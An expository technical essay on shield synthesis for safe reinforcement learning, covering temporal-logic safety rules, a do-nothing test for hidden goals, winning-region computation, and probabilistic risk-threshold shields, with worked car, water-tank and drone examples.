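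The second rule is a prohibition. The first can be made to look like one:

G ¬(submerged ∧ no oxygen)

This formula contains no F or U, and it passes the syntactic check for safety. But a submerged submarine that does nothing will run out of oxygen, so in practice the rule requires it to surface before then, and a shield that enforces the rule sometimes has to take it there. Alshiekh and colleagues report that the shielded agent never broke either rule and performed as well as the unshielded one.

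The goal is even less conspicuous in their hot-water tank example. One rule is that the tank must never run dry, G(level > 0). Water may keep flowing out, so the shield has to open the inflow valve when the level falls too low (the next section explains how it determines the level). This rule sets a goal because someone or something has to keep adding water, though the goal is no more worrying than that of the float in a toilet cistern.

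### The do-nothing test

We can test whether a rule is a prohibition by supposing that the agent stops acting after some finite trace that is not already a bad prefix. The rule is a prohibition if every such trace, continued this way, satisfies it whatever the environment does.

Formally, let each step be a pair (e, a), where e is the environment's part and a is the agent's action. A property P passes the test if, for every finite trace u that is not a bad prefix and every infinite sequence e₀e₁e₂... of environment moves,

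u (e₀, null)(e₁, null)(e₂, null)... is in P.

A safety property passes exactly when its monitor's table has no transition into "Violated" on a step where the agent does nothing. Without such a transition, an idle agent can never complete a bad prefix.

The email rule G(revoke → G ¬send) passes, because its monitor enters "Violated" only when the assistant sends something. The production target fails, because its monitor enters "Violated" if the line is idle at the last step with 99 units. The rules about oxygen and the empty tank also fail. Of the two deployment rules in the previous section, only the one with weak until passes.

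The formal class of safety properties therefore includes some that are not prohibitions. Conversely, an assistant can satisfy some liveness properties by doing nothing. One example is FG ¬send, "from some point on, the assistant sends nothing", which is a liveness property because any finite trace can be followed by silence. A designer who wants a constraint that never requires the system to bring anything about cannot rely on the label "safety property" and has to check whether doing nothing satisfies the constraint.

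The test has to cover every finite trace, not just the start of the run. For example, G(send → X log) requires the assistant to log each message one step after sending it. An assistant that never does anything complies, but one that has just sent a message has to act again, so the rule fails the test. The rule creates a duty, though the assistant can avoid it by not sending messages.

If two rules each pass the test and each can be satisfied at all, an agent that does nothing from the start satisfies both. A designer can therefore keep adding such rules without making them contradict each other. Claude can likewise satisfy all of Anthropic's hard constraints at once by doing nothing. Adding a deadline can create a contradiction, as in the example of the office door that had to stay locked at night.

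### Bans on acts and bans on states of the world

Whether a safety property can demand that something be achieved depends largely on which atomic propositions it contains. Heim and Dimitrova separate the propositions that the environment controls from those that the system controls. We can similarly separate propositions about the agent's own acts, such as "the assistant sends a message", from propositions about the state of the world, such as "the tank is empty". Both the agent and others may influence the state of the world.

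Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* traces to stories of 1941 and 1942, contains both kinds of ban. A robot may not injure a human being, and it may not allow one to come to harm through inaction. A simple version of each half is

G ¬(the robot injures someone)

G ¬(someone comes to harm)

A robot that stands still in a corner satisfies the first formula. The second is violated when a person falls off a ladder across the room, drinks too much, or gets into a fight. To keep it true, the robot would have to watch people and restrain them, often against their will. In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked when an agent should prevent a human from harming herself, and the second formula would require the agent to do so always.

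For an office assistant, the corresponding pair might be "never send a confidential file outside the company" and "no confidential file ever leaves the company". They sound so similar that a manager might well write the second while meaning the first. But any employee with a memory stick can break the second, so a planner that tries to guarantee it would have to control the employees, perhaps by reading their mail and removing their access to files.

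Some verbs that seem to name only an act also describe part of the resulting state of the world. Whether a robot injures someone depends on what happens after it issues a command, while whether the assistant sends a message is clear from the command itself. A designer who wants to ban only acts therefore has to name the commands, for example by forbidding fast arm movements whenever a sensor detects a person nearby. The sensor reading is a fact about the world, but it only determines when the ban applies, and the robot can comply by keeping its arm still.

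Restricting a rule to the agent's own acts is not enough to make it pass the test, as the logging rule shows:

| Rule | What the rule constrains | Can an idle agent violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| G(revoke → G ¬send) | the agent's acts | no |
| G(send → X log) | the agent's acts | yes, just after sending |
| G ¬(submerged ∧ no oxygen) | the state of the world | yes, if it is under water |
| G ¬(a confidential file leaves) | the state of the world | yes, if someone else takes a file out |

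The logging rule still differs from the last one in an important way, because the assistant can fulfil it with one command and doesn't need to influence anyone else.

### When doing nothing is harmful

One might object that the test favours inaction, which can be disastrous. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. The rule that the car must never go over the edge fails the test, because a car that receives no commands keeps rolling. Similarly, if a software agent has taken money out of one account and not yet paid it into another, stopping may be the worst thing it can do.

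This objection doesn't apply, because the test only sorts rules by what they require, not by whether designers should adopt them. The rule about the cliff is excellent, but it still gives the car a task.

A harder part of the objection to answer is that "doing nothing" may have no clear meaning. In Henzinger's model of real-time systems, an idle transition is available in every state and leaves the state unchanged. For a physical system such as the water tank, however, doing nothing could mean leaving the valve as it is or keeping it closed. The choice affects the result for another of the tank's rules, which says that the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. This rule passes if the null action leaves the valve alone, but fails if the null action closes it, because the valve may have opened only a second earlier.

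The test therefore always depends on a null action, which the designer has to specify. For an assistant that works through tool calls, "make no call" is a natural choice. For a car, some designers might prefer "brake gently and pull over", but that is a small driving policy that requires the car to see the road. Passing the test means less the more the null action involves.

How much a hidden goal in a safety rule matters depends on what the agent can do. The water tank's controller can only open and close a valve, so a hidden goal of keeping water in the tank is harmless. An office assistant that has to keep every confidential file inside the company has many more ways to do so, and the formula does not limit which of them it uses.

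## How is a shield computed, and what does its guarantee rest on?

A rule that passes the do-nothing test, such as the email rule, needs only a monitor that blocks forbidden actions, because the agent can always do nothing instead. Rules that fail the test are harder to enforce, because an action can obey the rule now and still leave the agent with no way to obey it later.

The car heading for a cliff has this problem. Alshiekh and colleagues give no numbers for this example, but a small version is easy to calculate.

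### How far ahead a car has to brake

Suppose a car is at distance d from the edge and has speed v. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, lower it by 1 or keep it, and then it moves forward by its new speed. It cannot reverse. The safety property is G(d ≥ 1).

When the car accelerates at d = 5 and v = 2, its speed rises to 3 and its distance falls to 2. This state still satisfies the property, so a monitor that checks only the next step permits the action. But the car can no longer avoid a violation. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, its speed falls only to 2 and its distance falls to 0. The monitor could block all three actions at this point, but the car would keep rolling.

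A monitor that checked two steps ahead would have prevented this, but any fixed number of steps is too few at a high enough speed. For example, at d = 45 and v = 10, a car that brakes from then on moves 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 1. These distances add up to 45, so the car reaches the edge at the ninth step.

In this example, we can calculate the answer for all speeds at once. A car that brakes continuously from speed v still travels

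(v − 1) + (v − 2) + ... + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

before it stops, and no other course of action takes it less far. It can therefore stay safe forever exactly when

d − v(v − 1)/2 ≥ 1

The states that satisfy this inequality form the winning region. Call the left-hand side the car's margin. Braking leaves the margin unchanged, because it uses up only distance that the formula has already subtracted. Keeping the same speed lowers the margin by v, and accelerating lowers it by 2v + 1. A shield can permit an action whenever the margin afterwards is at least 1:

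| State | Margin now | After braking | After keeping speed | After accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 5, v = 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| d = 3, v = 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| d = 2, v = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| d = 1, v = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A car that starts in the first row and always takes the fastest permitted action passes through all four rows. It stops one unit from the edge, where the shield permits it only to stay.

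### Turning a rule into a game

Only the car's own actions affect the car. Most systems are also affected by things in their environment, such as wind, customers or other drones. The standard approach treats the environment as an opponent in a safety game. "Opponent" here means only that the system has to stay safe whatever the environment does, not that the environment has intentions.

*Shield Synthesis* (2015), by Roderick Bloem and three co-authors, introduced shields as components attached to a system to enforce safety properties while it runs. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that learn. Könighofer and colleagues relate shields to the older supervisory control theory, in which a high-level controller can disable certain actions of lower-level controllers.

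Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from two automata, the specification automaton (the monitor from earlier sections) and an abstraction of the environment. The designer chooses an observer function that labels each real state, for example with the water level in a tank. The abstraction reads these labels and the agent's actions, and it enters an error state when it reads a sequence that should be impossible, such as a tank filling while the valve is closed. The abstraction is correct if the real environment can never drive it into the error state.

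The abstraction may allow many behaviors that never occur in the real environment, and it needs no probabilities. It can be finite even if the environment has infinitely many states. Computing the shield then takes three steps.

1. Combine the two automata. Each state g of the game is a pair, with one state from the specification automaton and one from the abstraction. At each turn the environment picks a label ℓ, the agent picks an action a, and both automata move. Write δ(g, ℓ, a) for the resulting state.

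2. Mark the states that count as a loss for the agent. These are the states in which the specification automaton has recorded a violation and the abstraction has not entered its error state.

3. Remove the states from which the environment can force a loss. Let W₀ contain every state that is not a loss, and let

Wᵢ₊₁ = { g in Wᵢ : for every label ℓ there is an action a with δ(g, ℓ, a) in Wᵢ }

Repeat this until a round removes nothing. The remaining set W is the winning region.

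The third step is a fixed-point computation because it stops at a set that the operation no longer changes. It must stop because there are only finitely many states to remove. For the car, the first round removes states such as d = 2, v = 3, where even braking breaks the rule at once. The second round removes d = 3, v = 3, because braking there leads to d = 1, v = 2, which the first round removed. If the car has a top speed of 10, the ninth round is the last to remove anything, and the remaining states are exactly those with a margin of at least 1.

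Könighofer and colleagues describe the same computation but start with the unsafe states. They repeatedly add "dangerous" states, from which the environment can force the system into an unsafe state. The running time is linear in the size of the game graph. In their drone example, one cell beside a building is dangerous because the wind can push the drone into the building whether it flies north or east. Some cells further away are also dangerous because two or three bad gusts in a row could carry the drone into the building.

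Once the program has W, the rest is short. A preemptive shield gives the agent the list

{ a : δ(g, ℓ, a) is in W }

A post-posed shield checks the action a that the agent has chosen. If δ(g, ℓ, a) is in W, the shield lets the action through. Otherwise it executes another action a′ for which δ(g, ℓ, a′) is in W. After each step the shield updates g with the executed action, which may differ from the one the agent chose.

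A preemptive shield leaves the final choice to the agent, but the agent must be able to take a list of permitted actions as input. A post-posed shield also works with a finished agent that was not designed to work with one.

A post-posed shield still needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. Alshiekh and colleagues allow any safe action, as long as it is always the same one in the same situation. They also suggest letting the agent rank its options and having the shield execute the highest-ranked safe one. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, pick the safe command numerically closest to the agent's own. They admit that this may not be best in the long run and call the choice of the best replacement an open problem. The closest safe value is at least a sensible guess for a steering angle, but it is less clear what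 the closest safe alternative to deleting a file would be.

### The water tank

The hot-water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues shows how several simple rules can combine into limits that none of them mentions. The tank holds up to 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. When the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and when it is closed, none do. The agent opens and closes the valve and tries to learn how to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The specification is

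G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The first line forbids the tank to run dry or overflow, and the other two are the three-second rule for the valve.

Combining the specification automaton with the abstraction gives a game with 602 states. This roughly matches one state for each combination of a hundred water levels and six stages of the valve's timing (open or closed, for one, two or at least three seconds), plus one state for all violations and one for all departures from the abstraction. Most of the states are winning.

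The finished shield never lets the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. This limit isn't written in the specification. It arises because the valve must stay open for three seconds once it opens, and the level can rise by up to 6 litres in that time if nothing flows out. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, which is allowed, but from 94 it can reach 100, which is not. If the valve could close again after one second, the shield could let it open at 97.

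The lower limit works the same way. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. Once closed, the valve has to stay closed for three seconds, and up to 3 litres may flow out in that time. Closing it at 4 litres leaves at least 1 litre, but closing it at 3 could leave the tank empty. With 1 litre left, opening the valve stops the level from falling, because at least as much water then flows in as out.

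The shield sometimes blocks an action that would have turned out fine. Alshiekh and colleagues show a state in which it blocks closing the valve because the abstraction allows the level to fall, although the level might well have stayed the same for a second.

### What Alshiekh and colleagues prove

They prove that the shield is correct, meaning that every trace the agent, the shield and the environment can produce together satisfies the specification, and that the shield never runs out of actions to offer. The proof follows the trace step by step from the game's start in W. By the definition of W, whatever label comes next, at least one action leads to another state in W, so the shield always has an action to permit. It permits only such actions, so the game never leaves W. One half of each game state is the current state of the specification automaton, so any violation of the specification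 would be recorded in the game state. Within W, the automaton can have recorded a violation only in states where the abstraction failed first.

The correctness claim alone would be easy to satisfy in many games; a shield for the car, for example, could brake at every step. The paper therefore also proves minimal interference, meaning the shield blocks an action only if it has to.

Suppose the shield blocks action a after some trace because the environment player could force a violation once a is taken. Alshiekh and colleagues then construct a second environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which everything the abstraction allows to happen next is equally likely. A violation of a safety property takes only finitely many steps, and each step the abstraction allows has a positive probability in this environment. So if the shield permitted a, a violation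 would have a positive probability there, whatever the agent did afterwards. A shield that has to work in every environment consistent with the abstraction must therefore block a.

Minimal interference is a narrower result than its name suggests, because it is relative to the shield's abstraction, and the real environment may be much less dangerous. If the pump behind the real tank never delivers more than 1 litre per second, blocking the valve at 94 litres serves no purpose. The theorem also gives every blocked action equal weight, whether or not it matters to the agent's task. A shield can therefore interfere minimally and still make the task impossible, as it would if a car's destination were at the very edge of the cliff.

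Minimal interference suits safety properties particularly well because, if any controller can enforce a safety property, there is a single most permissive one, which allows everything that any of the others allows. Corsi and colleagues use this known result. Liveness properties, such as "eventually release the update", generally have no such controller. A controller can satisfy this example by waiting ten steps, a thousand, or any other finite number before releasing the update. But a controller that permits waiting whenever any of these does would permit waiting forever, so the update might never be released.

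### Departures from the abstraction

The second step of the computation counts a state as a win for the agent if the abstraction has entered its error state, meaning that the agent's model of the world was wrong, even if the specification automaton has recorded a violation. This convention restricts the game to environments that behave as the abstraction allows. It is needed because the environment can pick any label at any turn, so it could make a full tank empty within a second. If such moves counted against the agent, it would lose from every state and no shield would exist.

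Alshiekh and colleagues call the state that stands for all these departures the paradise state, because the system wins from there whatever it does. If we follow their construction to the letter, the shield permits every action in this state, since every action leads to a winning state. For example, if the tank springs a leak and loses 3 litres in one second, the abstraction enters its error state. From then on, the shield no longer protects the tank and lets the agent close the valve even when the tank is nearly empty.

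In practice, the shield can detect the impossible label and at least raise an alarm. Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield needs a fallback strategy for states outside the winning region, such as braking, landing, or allowing only the safest action available. But the fallback comes without the guarantee. For example, when the car is at d = 3 and v = 2, the shield permits only braking. If the road is icy and braking has no effect for one step, the car keeps its speed of 2 and arrives at d = 1, where its margin is 0. The fallback strategy then brakes on dry road, but the car still goes over the edge.

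The designer could have included the ice in the abstraction, for example by allowing the brakes to fail for one step in total. The worst time for this is the first step, when the car is fastest. The braking distance then grows from v(v − 1)/2 to v(v + 1)/2, or from 45 to 55 at speed 10. A shield computed from this abstraction keeps the car slower, and its guarantee covers one icy step.

But an abstraction can be too cautious. If it allows the brakes to fail at any step, it also allows them to fail at every step, and the opponent in the game can choose that case. Then only a stationary car is safe, so the shield never lets it start. Könighofer and colleagues similarly observe that it is too optimistic to leave sensor and actuator faults out of the model, and too pessimistic to assume that sensors and actuators always fail. They use probabilities instead and accept a small risk, which the next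 section discusses.

The abstraction has to be broad enough to cover what the environment actually does, but narrow enough to leave the agent some permitted actions. Whether such an abstraction exists depends on the environment. For a water tank, the designer can look up the pump's capacity. Nobody has a comparable specification of how people can respond to an assistant's emails, and an abstraction that allows them to do anything may leave very little in the winning region.

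### Labels that are wrong

The correctness theorem guarantees that the sequence of labels and actions satisfies the specification, and it relies on the observer function to connect the labels to the world.

Suppose the car's distance sensor reads one unit too high. The car is at d = 4 with speed 2, but the shield receives d = 5 and lets it keep its speed. The car moves to d = 2, and the sensor reads 3. The shield makes the car brake to speed 1, which brings it to d = 1, and the sensor reads 2. The shield lets the car keep its speed again, and it goes over the edge at d = 0. The sensor reads 1, so the trace of labels still satisfies G(d ≥ 1) and the theorem holds.

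A designer who knows that the sensor may be off by one can easily fix this by requiring a reading of at least 2. A camera's mistakes in recognising pedestrians have no such simple bound. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the system out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

The code that assigns the labels is often ordinary, unverified software. For example, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library whose users have to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. In simple cases the function only copies the agent's coordinates. In others it has to round continuous measurements to the values that the model uses, and a rounding error could invalidate the shield's guarantee even if the proof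 is correct.

### Rules without a shield

Some specifications have no shield because the environment can always force a violation. Computer scientists call such a specification unrealisable. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, give an example that we can adapt to show how little it takes. At each step the environment supplies a whole number x and the system answers with a whole number y, under two rules:

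- If x is below 10, the next y must be greater than 9.
- If x is at least 10, y must not be greater than x.

These rules are realisable, because a system that always outputs 10 obeys both. In the paper's example, the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and an unverified controller outputs 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The first four outputs obey both rules. At the fifth step, the previous input of 5 requires an output above 9, and the current input of 10 requires an output of at most 10. The shield therefore replaces 11 with 10, the only number that satisfies both rules.

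If the first rule had "greater than 10" instead of "greater than 9", each rule would still look harmless, but an input of 5 followed by an input of 10 would leave the system without a legal answer. Since the environment can produce these inputs from any state, the winning region would be empty.

If the winning region is empty, the designer learns before deployment that the rules cannot all hold in every case the abstraction allows. The designer can then weaken a rule or, if the abstraction includes things that cannot really happen, make it more precise. Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirements if possible. The designer may be tempted instead to model the environment as better behaved than it is. A shield computed from such a model comes with the same proof as any other, but the proof covers only the modeled environment.

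Even if the winning region is not empty, the system has to start inside it. A shield installed when the car is already at d = 2 and v = 3 is too late to guarantee safety.

### Size and speed

The time needed to compute a shield grows linearly with the number of states in the game. But each yes-or-no feature of the environment doubles that number, so 30 features give about a billion states. Designers therefore leave out features that don't affect safety. A drone's shield, for example, can ignore the temperature and the package's destination.

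Könighofer and colleagues reported in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2025 that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. The figure comes from a 2020 paper that they also cite for the technique of leaving out irrelevant features, so it may well count the states of the full environment and not those of the much smaller model behind the shield. They describe the existing uses in robotics and autonomous driving as first steps. They also list settings with theoretical limits. If the shield sees only part of the state, finding the best policy can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Most verification problems for several agents without a central controller are also undecidable. Researchers have still built shields for both settings, for example by permitting only some of the safe actions.

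Recent work has reduced the computation needed for some parts of the process. One difficulty is that the safety specification may change while the system runs. Corsi and colleagues study a robot that moves through unknown territory and sees obstacles only when they are close. They divide the area it can see into a grid, which at its coarsest has 20 × 20 = 400 cells. Any combination of these cells might contain obstacles, so preparing a shield for every case would mean computing 2⁴⁰⁰ shields. Computing a new shield from scratch at every step is possible but slow.

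The dynamic shield method computes one small shield in advance for each cell, as if that cell held the only obstacle. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program keeps only the actions that all the corresponding shields permit. This can leave the robot in a state with no permitted action, because the only way around one obstacle leads into another. The program therefore runs the fixed-point computation again, but on a much smaller game that omits every action already excluded by any of those shields.

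On a personal computer, the preparation took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 minutes for the finest. During the run, adapting the shield took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, and was up to five times faster than computing it from scratch. However, the robot model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so a real robot with this computer would often have to wait for its shield.

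The dynamic shield treats everything outside the robot's view as an obstacle and keeps using the old shield until it finds a new one that is safe from the robot's current position. This preserves the guarantee as long as the obstacles don't move. In some of the simulations the robot got stuck, which Corsi and colleagues describe as a known problem with shields.

Ordinary LTL also requires an engineer to translate numbers into yes-or-no propositions, deciding by hand which ranges of speed or water level to distinguish. The method of Rodríguez and colleagues accepts formulas that contain numerical comparisons, such as y ≤ x, and does the translation automatically. They tested it on 13 specifications from an earlier paper on shields for numerical data. Producing the final numerical output took 0.157 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.557 for the earlier method. A faster version of the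 translation ignores some of the environment's weaker moves. It is just as safe, but the resulting shield sometimes overrides answers that were fine.

Even a fraction of a millisecond per shield call can be long compared with the running time of a small neural network. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured the overhead of calling a shield for numerical data at every step. They trained agents to reach a target in a simple two-dimensional world without hitting obstacles. For the five agents examined, the shield eliminated all collisions. It overrode only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions, but its overhead was 31 to 40 times.

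None of the five agents had collided in 100 random trials, but a verification program found inputs for each that would lead to a collision, so they could still benefit from a shield. The paper proposes using such a program in advance to find the regions where the agent is provably safe, and calling the shield only in the others. Shields that come from a small game like the water tank's have little need for this, because the shield can store the permitted actions for every state in a table and look them up.

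Pranger and Könighofer note that few reinforcement learning researchers have used shields, mainly because the existing tool, Tempest, did not integrate with their usual software. Users had to extract the shield from Tempest's output and connect it to their training program themselves. Their library, TempestPy, lets users compute a shield and attach it to an agent in a few lines of Python. It still stores every state of the model individually, which limits it to small state spaces. The paper does not report how long the shields take to compute.

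The software also includes a collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles, lava and hostile characters. It generates each world's model automatically from the same description as the environment, so the two agree by construction and the user does not have to translate observations into states. For any other environment, someone still has to write the model.

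## Does looking ahead turn the shield into a goal-seeker?

In the second of the four meanings from the introduction, a constraint is goal-free if enforcing it does not involve choosing actions by their predicted consequences. The shield for the car near the cliff may not meet this standard, since it blocks an action because of where the car could end up many steps later. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "planning ahead is the true power of synthesis", the method that produces their shields.

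### The winning region as a value function

Planning programs often use a value function, which gives the best payoff the agent can guarantee from each state. Suppose the payoff in the safety game is 1 if the system stays safe forever and 0 otherwise. Every state in the winning region then has value 1, because the system can guarantee its safety from there, and every other state has value 0. The value function therefore contains the same information as the winning region.

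The computation is the same too. Let V₀(g) be 1 if state g is not a loss and 0 if it is, and let

Vᵢ₊₁(g) = min( Vᵢ(g), min over ℓ of max over a of Vᵢ(δ(g, ℓ, a)) )

The environment picks the label ℓ that is worst for the system, and the system then picks the best action a. After i rounds, the states with value 1 are exactly those in the set Wᵢ from the fixed-point computation in the previous section. This procedure is a two-player version of value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. In a winning state, a preemptive shield permits exactly the actions that guarantee a payoff of 1.

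Computing a shield means solving a planning problem whose objective is to avoid something, even though the payoff has only two values. For example, a chess program that plays only to avoid losing has to look as far ahead as one that plays to win.

Rules that pass the do-nothing test require almost no planning. Every state in which such a rule is still unbroken has the value 1, and the computation stops without removing anything. The value function only repeats what the monitor already records. The case for calling a shield a goal-seeker therefore concerns the other rules, such as those about the cliff, the submarine's oxygen and the water tank.

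### What the payoff leaves open

Even for these rules, nearly all states have the same payoff. A car parked a kilometre from the edge and a car parked one unit from it both have the value 1. An agent rewarded for its distance from the edge would keep driving inland. The shield does not push the car inland, because a system in the winning region already has the highest possible payoff and can only keep or lose it.

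A preemptive shield also doesn't choose the agent's action. Alshiekh and colleagues describe it as a change to the agent's MDP that removes the unsafe actions from each state. The agent then uses its own policy to choose among the remaining actions.

This reply is convincing when the list of permitted actions is long, but less so when it is short. The water tank's controller has only two actions, so blocking one selects the other. If the level is too low to close the valve, the only permitted action is "open", whatever the agent would have preferred. In such states the combined system does exactly what a planner trying to avoid a violation would do, and it hardly matters which component formally makes the choice. Still, the plan determines the action only when a single action is permitted, whereas an objective such as fast delivery influences the agent at every step.

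### Choosing a replacement action

When a post-posed shield blocks an action and several others are safe, the winning region provides no basis for choosing among them.

Take the car at distance 5 and speed 2, and suppose that the agent tries to accelerate. The shield blocks this, but both braking and keeping the same speed are safe. The three obvious ways to choose give different results:

- An arbitrary but fixed choice, which is all that Alshiekh and colleagues require, might be to brake every time. The designer makes this choice in advance, without comparing outcomes.
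- The nearest action is to keep the speed, because this differs less from accelerating than braking does.
- The safest action is presumably to brake, which leaves a margin of 4 units instead of 2. But both actions have the value 1 in the safety game, so the shield needs the margin as an extra measure of safety.

A shield ranks permitted actions by their consequences only when it chooses the safest one. It then maximises the safety margin whenever it intervenes, although the rule G(d ≥ 1) requires only that the distance always be at least one unit.

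Pranger and Könighofer let users of their library supply any replacement rule. They suggest a fixed action such as braking or doing nothing, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest Q-value, which is the agent's estimate of the return from an action. This last option also ranks actions by their consequences, but it uses the agent's objective, so the shield adds none of its own.

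If the agent chooses its actions at random, the shield can also preserve the relative probabilities of the actions it allows. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) do this by removing the riskier actions and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. Suppose an agent accelerates with probability 0.6, brakes with 0.3 and keeps its speed with 0.1. If the shield removes accelerating, the agent brakes with probability 0.75 and keeps its speed with 0.25.

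An arbitrary choice of replacement action can be harmful. Suppose a shield blocks an office assistant from deleting a file. The definition of Alshiekh and colleagues would allow the shield to send an email instead, if no rule forbids it. The correctness proof does not exclude this, although nobody would build it on purpose. Under rules that pass the do-nothing test, the null action is always a safe replacement, so the designer's choice is difficult mainly for rules that already give the agent something to do.

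### Shields that weigh risks

In many environments, every useful action carries some risk, so a shield that allows none leaves the agent little to do. Könighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone in a grid where the wind had a 5 per cent chance of blowing it off course at each step. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone fly all the way around a building, which lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a risk of 3 or 5 per cent over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than the unshielded drone. With these two shields, the drone learned faster and received more reward than with no shield or with the strictest one.

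The value function of such a shield takes values between 0 and 1. Let r_h(s) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s, if the agent acts as safely as it can. This is 1 for unsafe states. For all others, r₀(s) is 0 and

r_h(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r_{h−1}(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A planner with the sole objective of avoiding a crash would compute the same numbers. The horizon h is there because even a tiny risk that recurs at every step leads to a violation eventually, so a shield with an unlimited horizon would be almost as strict as one that tolerates no risk.

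The designer then has to decide how much risk is too much. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Write val(a) for the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after action a, and optval for the smallest of these values. For a threshold δ between 0 and 1, their shield permits

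{ a : δ · val(a) ≤ optval }

With δ = 1 it permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

It makes a surprising difference whether such a ratio applies to the probability of a violation or to the probability of staying safe. Suppose that three actions keep the agent safe with probabilities 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60. A rule that requires at least 0.9 times the best safety probability sets the bar at 0.891 and permits two of them. If the probabilities are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, the bar falls to 0.18 and only one action passes. An absolute threshold of 0.9 permits two actions in the first situation and none in the second. The formula of Jansen and colleagues, with δ = 0.9, gives yet another result:

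| Probabilities of staying safe | At least 0.9 | At least 0.9 × the best | Jansen and colleagues, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 | 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | none | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.15 |

In the first row, the probabilities of a violation are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.40. With δ at 0.9, the formula blocks the second action because 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 is more than 0.01. In the second row, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95, and the formula allows the second action because 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 is less than 0.80. So the formula is strict when the agent is nearly safe and lenient when it is in serious trouble. If one action carries no risk, the formula blocks every action that carries any risk, unless δ is 0. To permit the second action in the first row, the designer would have to lower δ to 0.2. Heck and colleagues call this parameter hard to tune,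 and these examples show why.

Both relative rules always leave at least one action, since the safest one passes. An absolute threshold may leave none, so Pranger and Könighofer add a fallback that permits only the least risky actions. In the second row, that is the one with 0.20. Their shield needs to compare actions with each other only when none passes the threshold.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, where the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. With a horizon of ten steps, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent in a small maze with one ghost. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding it. The shield still raised the average score there from −129 to 340.

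These experiments also used iterative weakening. When the agent stops making progress towards its objective, the program lowers δ until progress resumes. This is sensible for a game, but it lets the agent's reward influence how much risk the shield permits. A designer who wants the constraint to be independent of the objective can't use iterative weakening.

### Computing the risk on the way

For the largest maze, the risk calculations took about six hours. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that calculates risks only for the next decision. While a robot drives down a corridor, for example, the program works out the risk of each turn it could take at the end. The program uses the same blocking rule as Jansen and colleagues, but applies it to whole stretches of movement instead of single steps.

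The test was a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which the shield had to prevent the agent's snake from colliding with its opponent. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in the worst case. With a horizon of 15 steps, the agent lost no game to a collision during training. After training, it won about 96 per cent of its games, compared with 54 per cent without a shield.

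The game's display colours each corridor by its risk, from green through yellow and orange to red. The shield needs only one cut-off on this scale to block actions, but it has to compute each corridor's risk to apply it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a shield without a cut-off. It combines the agent's policy with noisy sensor readings to produce a safer policy, so the risk estimates can affect the agent's choices even when no action is forbidden.

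### A limit on risk does not determine the shield

A cut-off for each action does not limit the total risk. Suppose an agent chooses four times between action A, which is safe, and action B, which causes a disaster with probability 0.1. The designer accepts a total risk of 0.1. At every step, the shield calculates the risk of B as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. That risk is 0.1, so the shield permits B. An agent that takes B every time causes a disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

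Könighofer and colleagues use this example in their 2025 review and acknowledge that the result is a clear downside of their approach. The shield could instead permit B only if the agent has not taken it before. They consider such rules conservative and hard to compute, because the rules restrict the agent for past risks that caused no harm.

Heck and colleagues show that a shield enforcing a risk limit sometimes has to interfere with an agent that was already within the limit. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an action that certainly leads to disaster, and the designer accepts a total risk of 0.5. An agent that would take the dangerous action in only one room, whichever it is, stays within the limit. But a shield that permits the dangerous action in both rooms also permits an agent that would take it in both, and that agent always ends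 in disaster. The shield therefore has to block the dangerous action in at least one room, which interferes with an agent that would take it only there.

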